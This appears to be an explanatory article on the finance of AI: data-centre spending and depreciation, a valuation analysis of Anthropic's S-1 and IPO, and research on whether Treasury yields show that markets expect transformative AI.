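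Analysts forecast a hyperscaler's revenue from its backlog, the signed orders it has not yet delivered. A cloud company with $400 billion of orders to deliver evenly over five years can expect $80 billion a year from them, if its data centres open on time and its customers can pay.

Some contracts are much easier to cancel than others. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI*, a research note for PitchBook, described an agreement under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, which would total about $45 billion from June 2026. But either company could end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could count on only about $3.75 billion at any time. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that Anthropic could not cancel 70%, by value, of seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion in total.

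Even if a customer can't cancel a contract, the supplier gets paid only if the customer has the money. Anthropic has made about $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments, including $121.3 billion to Google's cloud business, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. An analyst who counts these commitments in full as future revenue for Anthropic's suppliers is therefore assuming that Anthropic's own revenue will grow enough to pay for them. Analysts of different companies in the supply chain may seem to agree independently when they all rely on this one forecast.

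### How capital expenditure becomes a cost

A company usually pays for a server when it buys it, but its accountants spread the cost over the years the company expects to use it. The portion assigned to each year is called depreciation. Higher capital expenditure therefore reduces free cash flow immediately but profit only gradually.

Suppose a cloud company generates $150 billion a year in cash from its operations and raises capital expenditure from $60 billion to $150 billion. Its free cash flow falls from $90 billion to zero. If the equipment lasts five years, depreciation rises by only $18 billion in the first year, so profit falls much less than cash flow. If the company keeps spending at the higher rate, depreciation will be $90 billion a year higher by the fifth year.

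The same delay applies to the five companies' combined spending. The next table assumes that everything they have bought since 2022 lasts five years, and that they hold spending at the 2026 level. This overstates depreciation somewhat because buildings last much longer than chips, but Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data centre's cost.

| Year | Capital expenditure, $ billion | Depreciation, $ billion |
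|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 755 | 333 |
| 2027 | 755 | 453 |
| 2028 | 755 | 574 |
| 2029 | 755 | 680 |
| 2030 | 755 | 755 |

In this example, depreciation more than doubles in four years even though spending stays flat. The companies need much higher revenue to keep their profits level. An analyst who values them on next year's profit leaves out most of this cost.

The speed of the increase depends on how long each company assumes in its accounts that its equipment will last. If a company spreads the cost of $100 billion of chips over six years, it reports a yearly cost of $16.7 billion, compared with $25 billion over four years. The shorter lifespan lowers yearly profit by $8.3 billion before tax. At 20 times earnings, that would take about $167 billion off the company's value, even though it paid the same amount for the chips. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of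 its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half years.

Free cash flow is harder to inflate in this way, and it shows why the hyperscalers have begun to borrow more. For much of the past three years, they could pay for their data centres from the cash they earned. Wu reports that capital expenditure has since grown much faster than cash flow, and that companies had issued more than $250 billion of debt for AI investment by late August 2026, nearly double the previous year's pace.

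### How much revenue would pay for the chips?

David Cahn, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia Capital, made an influential early attempt to compare this spending with the revenue it would need. In *AI's $200B Question*, published in September 2023, he started with the chipmaker Nvidia, whose sales of AI chips were on course to reach about $50 billion a year. He doubled this to include the cost of running the chips, mainly energy, then doubled the result so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50% margin. A year's worth of chips would therefore have to bring in $200 billion over their lifetime. By June 2024, analysts expected Nvidia's sales to reach a pace of $150 billion a year, and the same calculation gave $600 billion.

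A rough version of Cahn's calculation for 2026 can start from the five companies' capital expenditure instead of Nvidia's sales. If the $155 billion they spent in 2022 represents all spending unrelated to AI, about $600 billion of the 2026 forecast is for AI. That already includes buildings, so it only has to be doubled once, for the margin, which gives $1.2 trillion in required revenue. Cahn's method would give a higher figure because it also counts electricity. Spread over five years, the $1.2 trillion is $240 billion a year, and each further year of spending at this level adds another $240 billion to the annual figure.

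Only what final customers pay counts as revenue here. If a business pays Anthropic, and Anthropic uses the money to rent computers from Google, adding both companies' sales would count the same dollar twice. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion at a yearly rate. It would take several developers of that size to cover even one year's spending.

Cahn's method probably exaggerates the shortfall for companies that use chips to improve products they already sell. If Meta's chips help it choose ads that more people click on, the gain appears as advertising revenue, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of that revenue to credit to AI.

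### Estimating an AI lab's accounts

The AI labs, which develop the most advanced models, were until recently private companies that published little about their finances. Analysts estimated those finances from leaks, usage data and run-rate revenue, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. The research firm SemiAnalysis, for example, models labs' finances separately for each product, price tier and type of customer.

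In October 2026 Anthropic replaced many of these guesses with figures in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. Rijo reports from the 2 November update that revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third.

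Customer counts are a poor guide to this revenue. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year. More than 1,900 of them exceeded $1 million, and about 250 exceeded $10 million. If every customer had paid only the minimum for its group, the total would have been about $5 billion, but actual revenue over the same period was $35.3 billion. Most of the revenue must therefore come from customers spending far above these minimums or from the many smaller customers. Damodaran (2026) notes in *The Anthropic IPO Arrives* that the five largest customers account for 25% of revenue, so a decision by one of them could noticeably change a forecast.

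Anthropic's profit depends on which costs the analyst includes. Its accounts for the first half of 2026 show a net loss of $80.7 billion, but nearly all of this came from a rise in the value of notes that investors could convert into shares. Its operating loss, which excludes this rise, was $693 million. Tully also excludes share-based pay and other non-cash items, which gives an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion.

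Estimates of the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of a product, vary for a similar reason. *Anthropic's third quarter results* (Shao, 2026) quotes an estimate of 85% from the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz, which subtracts only the cost of the computing power that serves customers. In June, Rolfes had expected about 44% for the second quarter, after subtracting a much broader measure of computing costs. The broader measure is more useful for a long-term forecast, because a lab that stopped training new models would save a lot of money but would probably soon lose customers to competitors.

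Rolfes expected the third quarter to show whether the improvement in margins would last, because a temporary discount on computing power from SpaceX was about to end. The S-1 suggests that the improvement partly reversed. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter and 58 cents in the third. The company blamed $5 billion of capacity rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts. On this measure, the margin fell from 52% to 42%, just above the 40% that Rolfes thought necessary to support a valuation of $965 billion.

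Free cash flow makes Anthropic look stronger. In the first half of 2026, its operations brought in $3.93 billion and it spent only $482 million on capital expenditure, which left about $3.45 billion. Anthropic rents most of its computers, so the cost of buying them appears mainly in the capital expenditure of the companies that own them. But it has begun to buy some of its own chips, and its capital expenditure is likely to rise as a result. It also has commitments of $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, about 25 times its revenue over the past year. These commitments are a large part of why Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, doubted that the company could justify the price it was then expected to seek.

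### How bankers arrived at a price

The bankers preparing Anthropic's listing based its valuation on revenue because it had no steady profit to multiply. Wang, in *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast*, reported in August that the company projected revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. Bankers and investors compared this projection with the company's enterprise value, the value of its shares plus its debts minus its cash. They rarely use revenue projected two years ahead, but Anthropic was growing so fast that its current-year revenue was a poor guide to its size at maturity.

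To choose a multiple, they looked at listed companies that seemed similar. The software company Palantir traded at 53 times its expected 2026 revenue, and SpaceX and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare both traded at 41.6 times. Anthropic looks cheap by comparison, since $1.5 trillion is about 30 times its 2026 revenue if its fourth-quarter sales only match those in the third. But the method works only if investors have priced the other companies correctly. If AI shares in general are too expensive, a valuation based on them will also be too high.

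Comparisons with past listings made Anthropic look expensive. Shao cites research by the finance professor Jay Ritter, which found that only 14 of 4,110 American listings between 1980 and 2024 priced a company at more than 40 times its revenue over the previous year. On average, those 14 did worse than the market. For Anthropic, 40 times revenue was about $1.41 trillion. But 14 companies are a small sample, and the past year's revenue is a poor guide to the value of a company whose quarterly sales grew twelvefold in that time.

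### The terms of Anthropic's listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 in its IPO, above its planned range of $70 to $78, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). It sold 1.127 billion shares to the public for $93.5 billion, including extra shares that its banks had an option to buy, according to its 20 November announcement (Anthropic, 2026). Existing shareholders received $1.9 billion of this, and Anthropic received the rest. Seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price, without ordinary voting rights.

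Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) notes that the $1.5 trillion is a fully diluted valuation. It includes shares that do not yet exist but that employees and others have a right to receive, and implies about 18.1 billion shares. FutureSearch, a company that uses AI to make forecasts, valued the existing shares at $1.08 trillion to $1.15 trillion for a listing price in the low to mid $80s. Different ways of counting shares also explain why news reports valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion when trading opened and at $1.3 trillion when it closed. The opening figure fits the fully diluted count, while the closing figure implies about 13.4 billion shares, close to the number of existing shares.

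The fully diluted figure is better for working out how much profit a buyer needs the company to make, because the holders of those future shares will also have a claim on its profits. The public bought only about 6% of the fully diluted shares in the listing, but the price they paid is used to calculate the headline value of the whole company.

### Working backwards from $83

A reverse DCF calculates how the company must perform to justify its listing price. Suppose a buyer wants a return of 12% a year, the rate Rolfes assumes, for ten years. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that there will be no dividends, so the whole return must come from a higher share price. Each $83 share must be worth about $258 in November 2036.

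By then the company should be mature enough to value on its profit. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the average company in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large and mostly technology companies, traded at 25 times forward earnings. If Anthropic has the same multiple in 2036 and keeps 30% of its revenue as profit after tax, the calculation is:

Value needed in 2036: $1.5 trillion × 1.12^10 = $4.66 trillion
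Yearly profit needed: $4.66 trillion / 25 = $186 billion
Yearly revenue needed: $186 billion / 0.30 = $621 billion

Ritter told Shao that only a handful of companies, including Alphabet, Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft, have ever earned $100 billion in a year. Anthropic would have to earn nearly twice that.

This calculation leaves out new shares that Anthropic issues after the listing, for example to pay its staff. If the number of shares grows by 2% a year, the company has to be worth more for each share to reach $258. The table also shows how the answer depends on the return the buyer requires. Growth rates start from Anthropic's annualized revenue of $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

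| Required return | New shares a year | Value needed in 2036 | Revenue needed | Revenue growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | none | $3.2 trillion | $430 billion | 20% |
| 12% | none | $4.7 trillion | $620 billion | 25% |
| 12% | 2% | $5.7 trillion | $760 billion | 27% |
| 15% | none | $6.1 trillion | $810 billion | 28% |

Growth of 25% a year may seem modest for a company that grew by 47% in its latest quarter. Much of the thesis depends on the next two years, because if Anthropic reaches $195 billion in 2028, the middle of its projection, it would need to grow by only about 16% a year after that to reach $620 billion in 2036. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) makes a similar point about the $2 trillion valuation suggested in press reports. It assumes that after one more year, Anthropic will grow as fast as Alphabet did in its best decade from a similar size. On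 that assumption, if next year's revenue is about $82 billion, a buyer would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year over ten years, less than on American government bonds. If it is about $193 billion, the buyer would earn 11.4% to 13.9% a year.

The multiple in 2036 matters even more than the required return. In August, Damodaran (2026) calculated in *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* that a $2 trillion Anthropic would need revenue of close to $1.2 trillion if the AI market matures in ten years. He used the same 30% margin and a lower required return of 10%. The lower return reduces the revenue needed, but his result implies a multiple of only about 14 times profit in the final year, which increases it. Scaled down to the actual listing price, his figure becomes about $900 billion. Someone who uses a multiple of 25 is assuming that in 2036 investors will still expect fast growth, or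 will accept a much lower return than 12%.

Rolfes looked only as far as 2030. He estimated that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue that year, and would have to turn 30% to 35% of it into free cash flow, to justify its May valuation of $965 billion. The listing price is more than 50% higher and falls within his most optimistic scenario, in which the company is worth $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion, revenue reaches $400 billion to $500 billion, and 40% to 45% of it becomes free cash flow. *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the research firm New Constructs calculated that Anthropic would need twice Nvidia's profits by 2035 to justify a $2 trillion valuation, and thought the company might be worth only $144 billion.

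Anthropic's cash makes the price somewhat easier to justify. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and received about $118 billion from the listing before fees, so cash is about a sixth of the $1.5 trillion. If the company never needed this money, the rest of the business would have to reach only about $520 billion in revenue to give a 12% return. But given its commitments, it will probably spend most of the cash on computing power to reach that revenue.

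In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (Phalippou, 2026), the finance professor Ludovic Phalippou objects to such valuations, arguing that their inputs usually matter far more than the mathematics and that nobody knows what the AI industry will look like in five years. The gap between $430 billion and $900 billion supports his argument. A reverse DCF can't show that $83 is the right price, but it replaces a vague question about whether AI will be important with narrower ones about revenue and margins, which investors can check as results come out. Damodaran similarly says that his method cannot establish whether Anthropic is worth $2 trillion, but that it shows why one year of rapid growth is not enough reason to buy at any price.

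Under the same assumptions, the fall in Anthropic's share price during its first day of trading reduced the revenue the company would need in 2036 to justify its share price from about $830 billion to about $725 billion. Probably few of the people trading had such a forecast in mind.

### Different forecasts behind the same price

A price depends on the average of all possible outcomes, so a revenue figure of $620 billion is not the market's prediction. Buyers with very different views of Anthropic's future could all have paid $83 for a 12% expected return.

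| Belief about Anthropic's value in 2036 | Average value | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|
| It will certainly be worth $4.65 trillion | $4.65 trillion | none |
| 20% chance of $12 trillion, 50% chance of $4.5 trillion, otherwise nothing | $4.65 trillion | 30% |
| 31% chance of $15 trillion, otherwise nothing | $4.65 trillion | 69% |

The buyer in the last row thinks the shares will probably become worthless, but expects about $2 trillion of yearly revenue if the company succeeds, more than three times as much as the buyer in the first row. This buyer reasons about a listed company as a venture investor would. We therefore can't tell from the price alone that investors expect revenue of $620 billion, or even that they think the company will probably survive.

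These buyers would also react differently to news. If the buyer in the last row lowers their estimate of the chance of success from 31% to 25%, they would value the shares 19% lower, even if their picture of success stays the same. A safety incident, a new law or a competitor's breakthrough could easily change the estimate by that much. The buyer in the first row would have to cut their forecast of Anthropic's revenue or margins to lower their valuation by the same amount.

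Buyers may also require different returns. An investor who requires 8% and expects $430 billion of revenue would pay the same $83 as one who requires 15% and expects $810 billion. Prices of share options, which pay out only if a share rises above or falls below a stated price, can show how wide a range of outcomes traders consider possible. But most options expire within two or three years, long before anyone will know Anthropic's revenue in 2036.

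### How much of the market's price depends on growth?

Analysts can apply the same reasoning to the whole stock market by asking what shares would be worth if profits never grew. Without growth, the P/E formula becomes 1 / r. The bank Morgan Stanley uses a required return of 8.75%, which gives a no-growth P/E of 11.4, as Joseph (2026) explains in *The Simple Test To See Through AI Stock Hype*. Anything that investors pay above this is for future growth, so its share of the price is:

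growth share = (P/E − 11.4) / P/E

Morgan Stanley found that growth made up an average of 35% of the price of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, between 1961 and 2025. By the end of 2025, that percentage had reached the mid-50s. The index then traded at 21.9 times the profit expected for 2026, and the simple formula gives 48% for that multiple. Morgan Stanley's higher figure would fit a P/E of about 25, so the bank probably used past profits, which were lower than those expected for 2026.

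The result depends heavily on the required return. If investors accept 7%, the no-growth P/E rises to 14.3, and growth accounts for only 35% of the price at 21.9 times earnings, the same as its long-run average share. The high share at the end of 2025 may therefore mean that investors expected unusual growth from AI, had come to accept lower returns, or both.

The formula can mislead for AI companies because it treats current profits as permanent. Wu's group of technology and AI-related shares traded at 28.5 times forward earnings in October 2025 and about 20 times in August 2026, before the autumn sell-off. By the formula, the growth share fell from 60% to 43%. Investors may have become less hopeful about growth, but they may also have doubted that existing profits would last. Chipmakers earn unusually high margins during a shortage, and the hyperscalers have yet to report most of the depreciation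 on their new data centres. If profits are temporarily high, a price of 20 times earnings depends more on future growth than the 43% suggests.

Anthropic has no steady profit to put into the formula, but we can estimate what it would be worth if it stopped growing today and already had its mature margin. A 30% margin on $68 billion of revenue is about $20 billion a year, and 11.4 times that is roughly $230 billion. Even on this generous assumption, about 85% of the listing price is for future growth.

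When growth has made up a large part of the price of the whole market, later returns have tended to be lower. In the quarter of Morgan Stanley's sample where growth made up the smallest part of the price, shareholders earned 11.6% a year over the next ten years, compared with 7.6% a year in the quarter where it made up the largest part. The bank describes the link as only moderate and does not recommend using it to decide when to buy or sell. The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the years from 1961 to 2025 contain only six ten-year periods that don't overlap.

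## Do financial markets expect AI to transform the economy?

Share prices don't clearly show whether investors expect AI to transform the whole economy. Anthropic, for example, could justify its listing price by taking business from other companies while the economy grows at its usual rate. Several economists have therefore studied US government bonds (Treasuries), which pay the same amount whichever AI company succeeds, to learn whether investors expect transformative AI. Transformative AI means AI that greatly changes economic growth or living standards, or threatens human survival.

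The argument concerns the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. Investors can observe it directly in the yields of inflation-linked bonds, such as the US Treasury's TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys the bond at today's price and holds it until repayment, so the yield falls when the price rises.

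### Why abundance and extinction could both raise interest rates

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that long-term real interest rates should be high if investors expect AI either to raise world output growth above 30% a year or to cause human extinction soon. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be far richer in ten years, or dead. When fewer people want to lend, borrowers have to offer more interest.

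A standard formula combines these motives:

r = ρ + δ + γμ − ½γ²σ²

- r is the real interest rate on a safe bond.
- ρ is impatience, the yearly rate at which people discount future well-being simply because it comes later.
- δ is the yearly chance of extinction.
- γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, someone who can spend twice as much values an extra dollar half as much. If γ is 2, they value it a quarter as much.
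- μ is the expected yearly growth of consumption.
- σ is the standard deviation of that growth, a measure of how uncertain it is.

The last term has a minus sign because people who are unsure of their future income save more as a precaution, which lowers interest rates.

For an ordinary economy, take impatience of 1%, no risk of extinction, growth of 2% with a standard deviation of 2%, and γ = 1. For a fast-growing one, raise growth to 30% and leave the rest unchanged:

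Ordinary growth: 1% + 0% + 2% − 0.02% ≈ 3%
Fast growth: 1% + 0% + 30% − 0.02% ≈ 31%

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish gave the same two results in a January 2023 blog post that preceded the paper. A 5% yearly chance of extinction with ordinary growth would give a real interest rate of about 8%. Real rates in their historical data never went above 5%.

The formula also shows why share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates. The price of a share depends on r − g, the required return minus the growth of profits. If profits grow as fast as the economy and γ is 1, faster growth raises r and g by the same amount and leaves valuations unchanged. If γ is 2, r rises twice as much as g, and shares fall even though the economy is growing faster. Fear of extinction would lower share prices too. A rise in interest rates is a clearer signal because expecting either rapid growth or extinction would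 raise them.

### How well does the theory fit the past?

Chow and colleagues compared yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with later economic growth. When real rates were higher, growth over the next 10 to 20 years tended to be faster. The periods overlap and the four economies tend to grow together, so the data contain far fewer independent observations than they seem to. Their 2023 paper also reports similar results using surveys of growth expectations, and using real rates calculated from inflation forecasts for 89 countries. Earlier studies, many of which used short-term rates or cruder measures of expected inflation, had found a weak or even negative link.

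No comparable data exist for extinction, so the blog post relies on evidence about individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. People seem to invest less in a future they may not live to see. It is less certain that they would react the same way to a danger that is shared, hard to picture and disputed by experts.

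### A chance of transformation raises yields much less than a certainty

No investor is certain that the economy will grow 30% a year, and a chance of such growth affects long-term yields surprisingly little. A bond's price, like a Kalshi contract's, gives more weight to futures in which people value an extra dollar more. Suppose AI might start growth of 30% a year ten years from now. If it does, people will be nearly 200 times richer when a 30-year bond bought today is repaid than when the boom began, and an extra dollar will be worth almost nothing to them. The bond's value today therefore comes almost entirely from the futures in which the boom doesn't happen.

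With the same figures as before, a 20% chance of such a boom raises the 30-year real yield from 3% to only about 3.7%, and a 50% chance raises it to 5.3%. The results for extinction are almost identical, since a dollar is also worth nothing if nobody is alive to spend it. Yields on shorter bonds rise more if the change could come before the bonds are repaid. A 50% chance of extinction within ten years would add about 7 percentage points to a ten-year yield.

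Actual yields were far below these levels. In the United States, ten-year and 30-year real yields both ended 2022 at 1.6%, and the 30-year yield had fallen below zero earlier that year. In autumn 2021 Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were firmly rejecting the idea that transformative AI would arrive within ten years. The ten-year yields support this conclusion well. The 30-year yields are much weaker evidence against, say, a 20% chance of transformative AI within three decades, because such a chance would move yields by less than interest rates ordinarily fluctuate.

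### Long timelines or mispriced bonds?

Chow and colleagues argue that if markets pool information well, low real rates are evidence that transformative AI is decades away, and people who expect it sooner should reconsider. But if those people are right, bonds are badly mispriced, and anyone who agrees with them can profit by borrowing at low rates or betting that rates will rise. The blog post estimates that investors could then make at least $1 trillion in Treasuries alone.

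That profit would be hard to collect. A trader could sell a 30-year inflation-linked bond short and buy it back after its yield rises. For a bond that makes a single payment at maturity, the price falls by about 25% if the yield rises from 1.6% to 2.6%, and rises by about 35% if the yield falls to 0.6%. If the yield falls first, the trader may have to close the position at a loss years before being proved right. Few investment funds have clients who would wait 30 years. The winnings would also come when money matters less or when nobody can collect them.

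The trader can profit before transformative AI arrives if other investors start to expect it. Someone who made this bet at the end of 2022 had probably made money by May 2026, when the 30-year real yield was 2.7%. If AI caused the whole rise in the yield, and investors saw no chance of transformation in 2022, they would now see a 28% chance of it over the life of the bond. But central banks, government borrowing and investors' appetite for safe assets also affect yields, so this figure shows only how strong such beliefs could be, given current yields.

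AI can raise interest rates even if no one expects it to transform the economy. As AI companies borrow more to build data centres, other borrowers have to offer higher yields to compete with them. Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) reported in June that Treasury yields were higher than at the start of the year, partly for this reason. *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, 2026), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, lists several ways this borrowing can affect long-term rates. MSCI is more sceptical in *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026). It reports that investors had begun to demand a larger premium for holding many hyperscalers' bonds, so these bonds were becoming a poorer substitute for Treasuries and competing with them less.

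### Could AI speed up growth and still lower interest rates?

The last term of the formula allows for this. With γ = 3, raising the standard deviation of growth from 2% to 15% lowers the real rate by about 10 percentage points, enough to cancel the effect of an extra 3.3 points of expected growth. A technology that might produce abundance, mass unemployment or little change could plausibly increase uncertainty that much.

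The effect on interest rates also depends on who gets richer. If AI enriches only its owners, everyone else still has good reason to save. Chow and colleagues reply that wealthier people have more influence on interest rates, so a rich minority's wish to spend sooner would outweigh everyone else's wish to save. They add that growth of 30% a year could hardly happen without benefiting most people. Other economists dispute the first reply's assumption that the people who get rich from AI also set the price of safe bonds.

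The economist Caleb Maresca has built one model in which AI raises interest rates and another in which it lowers them. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), each household's share of future AI labour depends on how wealthy it is when the technology arrives. Households compete to build up wealth beforehand, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. A later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), allows for differences in what households own and the risks they face. In its model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero and the extra return that investors require on shares rises from 6% to more than 20%.

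Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth can mean more of the same goods, which people value less as they get more of them, or it can mean new goods, such as a cure for a disease. Someone who expects such a cure to be available in 20 years has a strong reason to save for it, even if they also expect to be rich.

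These objections weaken the dilemma. Low interest rates are good evidence against widely shared, near-certain explosive growth, but poor evidence against growth that is uncertain or mostly benefits people who already own a lot. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

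### What bond yields do when a new model comes out

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so it may be easier to learn from how rates change after news about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) measures how Treasury yields changed around the release of major AI models. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, with models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

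On average, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after a new AI model was released. The simple theory predicts that yields should rise if a new model makes investors expect faster growth. Yields on TIPS also fell, so lower expected inflation cannot fully explain the decline. The declines began up to 15 trading days before the release. Some information had probably leaked by then, since companies often let outside experts try a model early.

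Andrews and Farboodi then separated good news about AI progress from bad by checking how forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, changed around each release. The median forecast date for the arrival of a "general" AI system moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly around the first group but showed no reliable change around the second.

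### Could the decline be a coincidence?

Thirty events are a small sample, and much else happened in these years. For example, two of the releases came on the same day in March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Andrews and Farboodi used three tests to check whether chance could have produced the pattern.

The permutation test replaces the release dates with random trading days from the same years and repeats the calculation 5,000 times. If yields often fall as much around random days as around the releases, the releases are probably irrelevant. This test assumes that labs choose their release dates roughly at random within a year, but they may time their releases in response to one another. The time-shift test avoids that assumption by keeping the pattern of releases and sliding the series of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. Its sample is smaller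 because it has to leave out releases after early July 2025.

The results are p-values. A p-value of 4% means that a change at least this large would occur 4% of the time if releases had no connection with yields. The values in the table include a correction for testing many bonds.

| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Permutation | 3.9% | 13.2% |
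| All 30 | Time shift | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| 17 that brought forecasts forward | Permutation | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 17 that brought forecasts forward | Time shift | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| 13 that pushed forecasts back | Permutation | 97.6% | 74.4% |
| 13 that pushed forecasts back | Time shift | 100% | 100% |

The evidence is fairly strong for the weeks just around a release that brought forecasts forward, but weaker over the longer period. On average, yields stay low for six weeks, but across all 30 releases such a movement could easily be chance.

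A clear result for one group and an unclear one for the other do not prove that the groups differ. The rank-correlation test therefore ranks the releases by how far the Metaculus date moved and compares that order with the changes in yields. Yields tended to fall most where the forecast moved forward most. For 20-year Treasuries, the correlation was 0.59 in the shorter window, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The p-value for all the bonds together was 0.3% in the shorter window and 44% in the longer one.

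The pattern also remained after Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. For long-term bonds, it held when they drew the random dates only from days with other scheduled events, such as Federal Reserve meetings. Leaving out any single release changed the result little, but leaving out some combinations of two or three made it statistically insignificant. Surprisingly, neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved consistently around the releases.

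### Slower growth, or fewer extreme outcomes?

Taken literally, the formula allows two main explanations for falling yields. Investors may have lowered their forecasts of consumption growth, or they may have come to see a smaller chance of either extinction or such abundance that money loses its value. Andrews and Farboodi found that changes in uncertainty explained very little in their simple model.

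The required changes in belief are large. With γ = 2, the average release would have to lower expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lower the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the reductions in growth would add up to 1.47 points, most of the 2% a year that economists consider normal. It is hard to believe that investors lowered their growth expectations this much in response to three years of rapid AI progress, and it would be odd for them to do so when a release leads forecasters to expect general AI sooner.

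Early readers nevertheless took the result as a sign that investors doubted AI would transform the economy. The version they read covered releases in 2023 and 2024. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its own question with "No", and MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* suggested that investors may not expect AI to bring widespread gains in American living standards. The July 2026 version of the study concludes almost the opposite, that investors "may take seriously the possibility of transformative impacts". It uses more data, but the larger change was that other economists had proposed explanations in which yields fall because investors expect AI to succeed.

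### Gains for people who save

In one such explanation, modeled by Maresca (2026), AI moves income from workers to shareholders. If the people who buy safe bonds live mostly on their wages and expect AI to lower those wages, they will save more and accept a lower yield, even while total output grows faster.

Another explanation does not require anyone to lose from AI. Wealthy households save a larger share of their income than other households. If good news about AI makes them richer, they have more money to invest, and some of it goes into government bonds. Andrews and Farboodi attribute this idea to the economist Ricardo Caballero. In his model, the resulting low interest rates help sustain high share prices and more investment in AI. The New York Fed (2026) makes the related point that total consumption may grow more slowly than productivity if the workers who gain from AI save much of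 what they earn.

Both explanations fit the direction of the change in yields, but share prices are some evidence against them. If model releases make shareholders richer, shares should rise around the same dates, and on average they did not. Any gains may have been too small to detect, because stocks normally fluctuate much more than bonds.

### Safer government debt

The yield on a Treasury bond also includes compensation for the risk that the US government will default or let inflation reduce the real value of its debt. In *America's Risky Debt*, published in August 2026, Lustig argues that policymakers still treat Treasuries as safe even though investors have become less willing to pay extra for their safety. If so, news that improves the government's finances should lower yields.

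Lustig developed this explanation with Kung and Paron in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Tax revenue rises when the economy grows faster, while spending on pensions and healthcare depends more on the number of old people. Faster growth therefore leaves the government more money to pay its lenders, so anyone who owns a Treasury bond is also betting on productivity growth. The bet fails if politicians give the extra money away. Congress cut taxes in 2001 and 2003, and the budget surpluses of the late 1990s disappeared within a couple of years.

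Other estimates suggest that the windfall could be modest. Economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve estimate that AI could cut the American deficit by $2.2 trillion by 2036, but that the disruption it causes could cancel more than half of that (described in Bove, 2026). For example, displaced workers would need support, and people who live longer would draw pensions for longer.

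An estimate of how bond investors react to budget news also makes it hard to explain the whole decline in this way. *Can Treasury Markets Add and Subtract?* (Gomez Cram, Kung and Lustig, 2025) uses changes in yields when officials publish the expected cost of new laws, and estimates that a lasting increase in the deficit of 1% of GDP raises the ten-year yield by 0.0675 percentage points. For yields to fall by 0.1 points after a single AI release, investors would have to expect it to reduce the deficit permanently by about 1.5% of GDP. Thirty such reductions would total 44% of GDP, more than the federal government spends. Faster growth may affect yields more than a new law does, because its benefits compound, but probably not by enough to close this gap.

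Andrews and Farboodi also looked at the price of insurance against an American default and found no strong pattern around the releases. Yields on the bonds of creditworthy companies fell along with Treasury yields around the releases that brought forecasts forward. If Treasury yields had fallen only because investors thought the government less likely to default, the gap between company and Treasury yields should have widened, but it did not. This test is not decisive, because AI news may also have changed investors' view of the companies.

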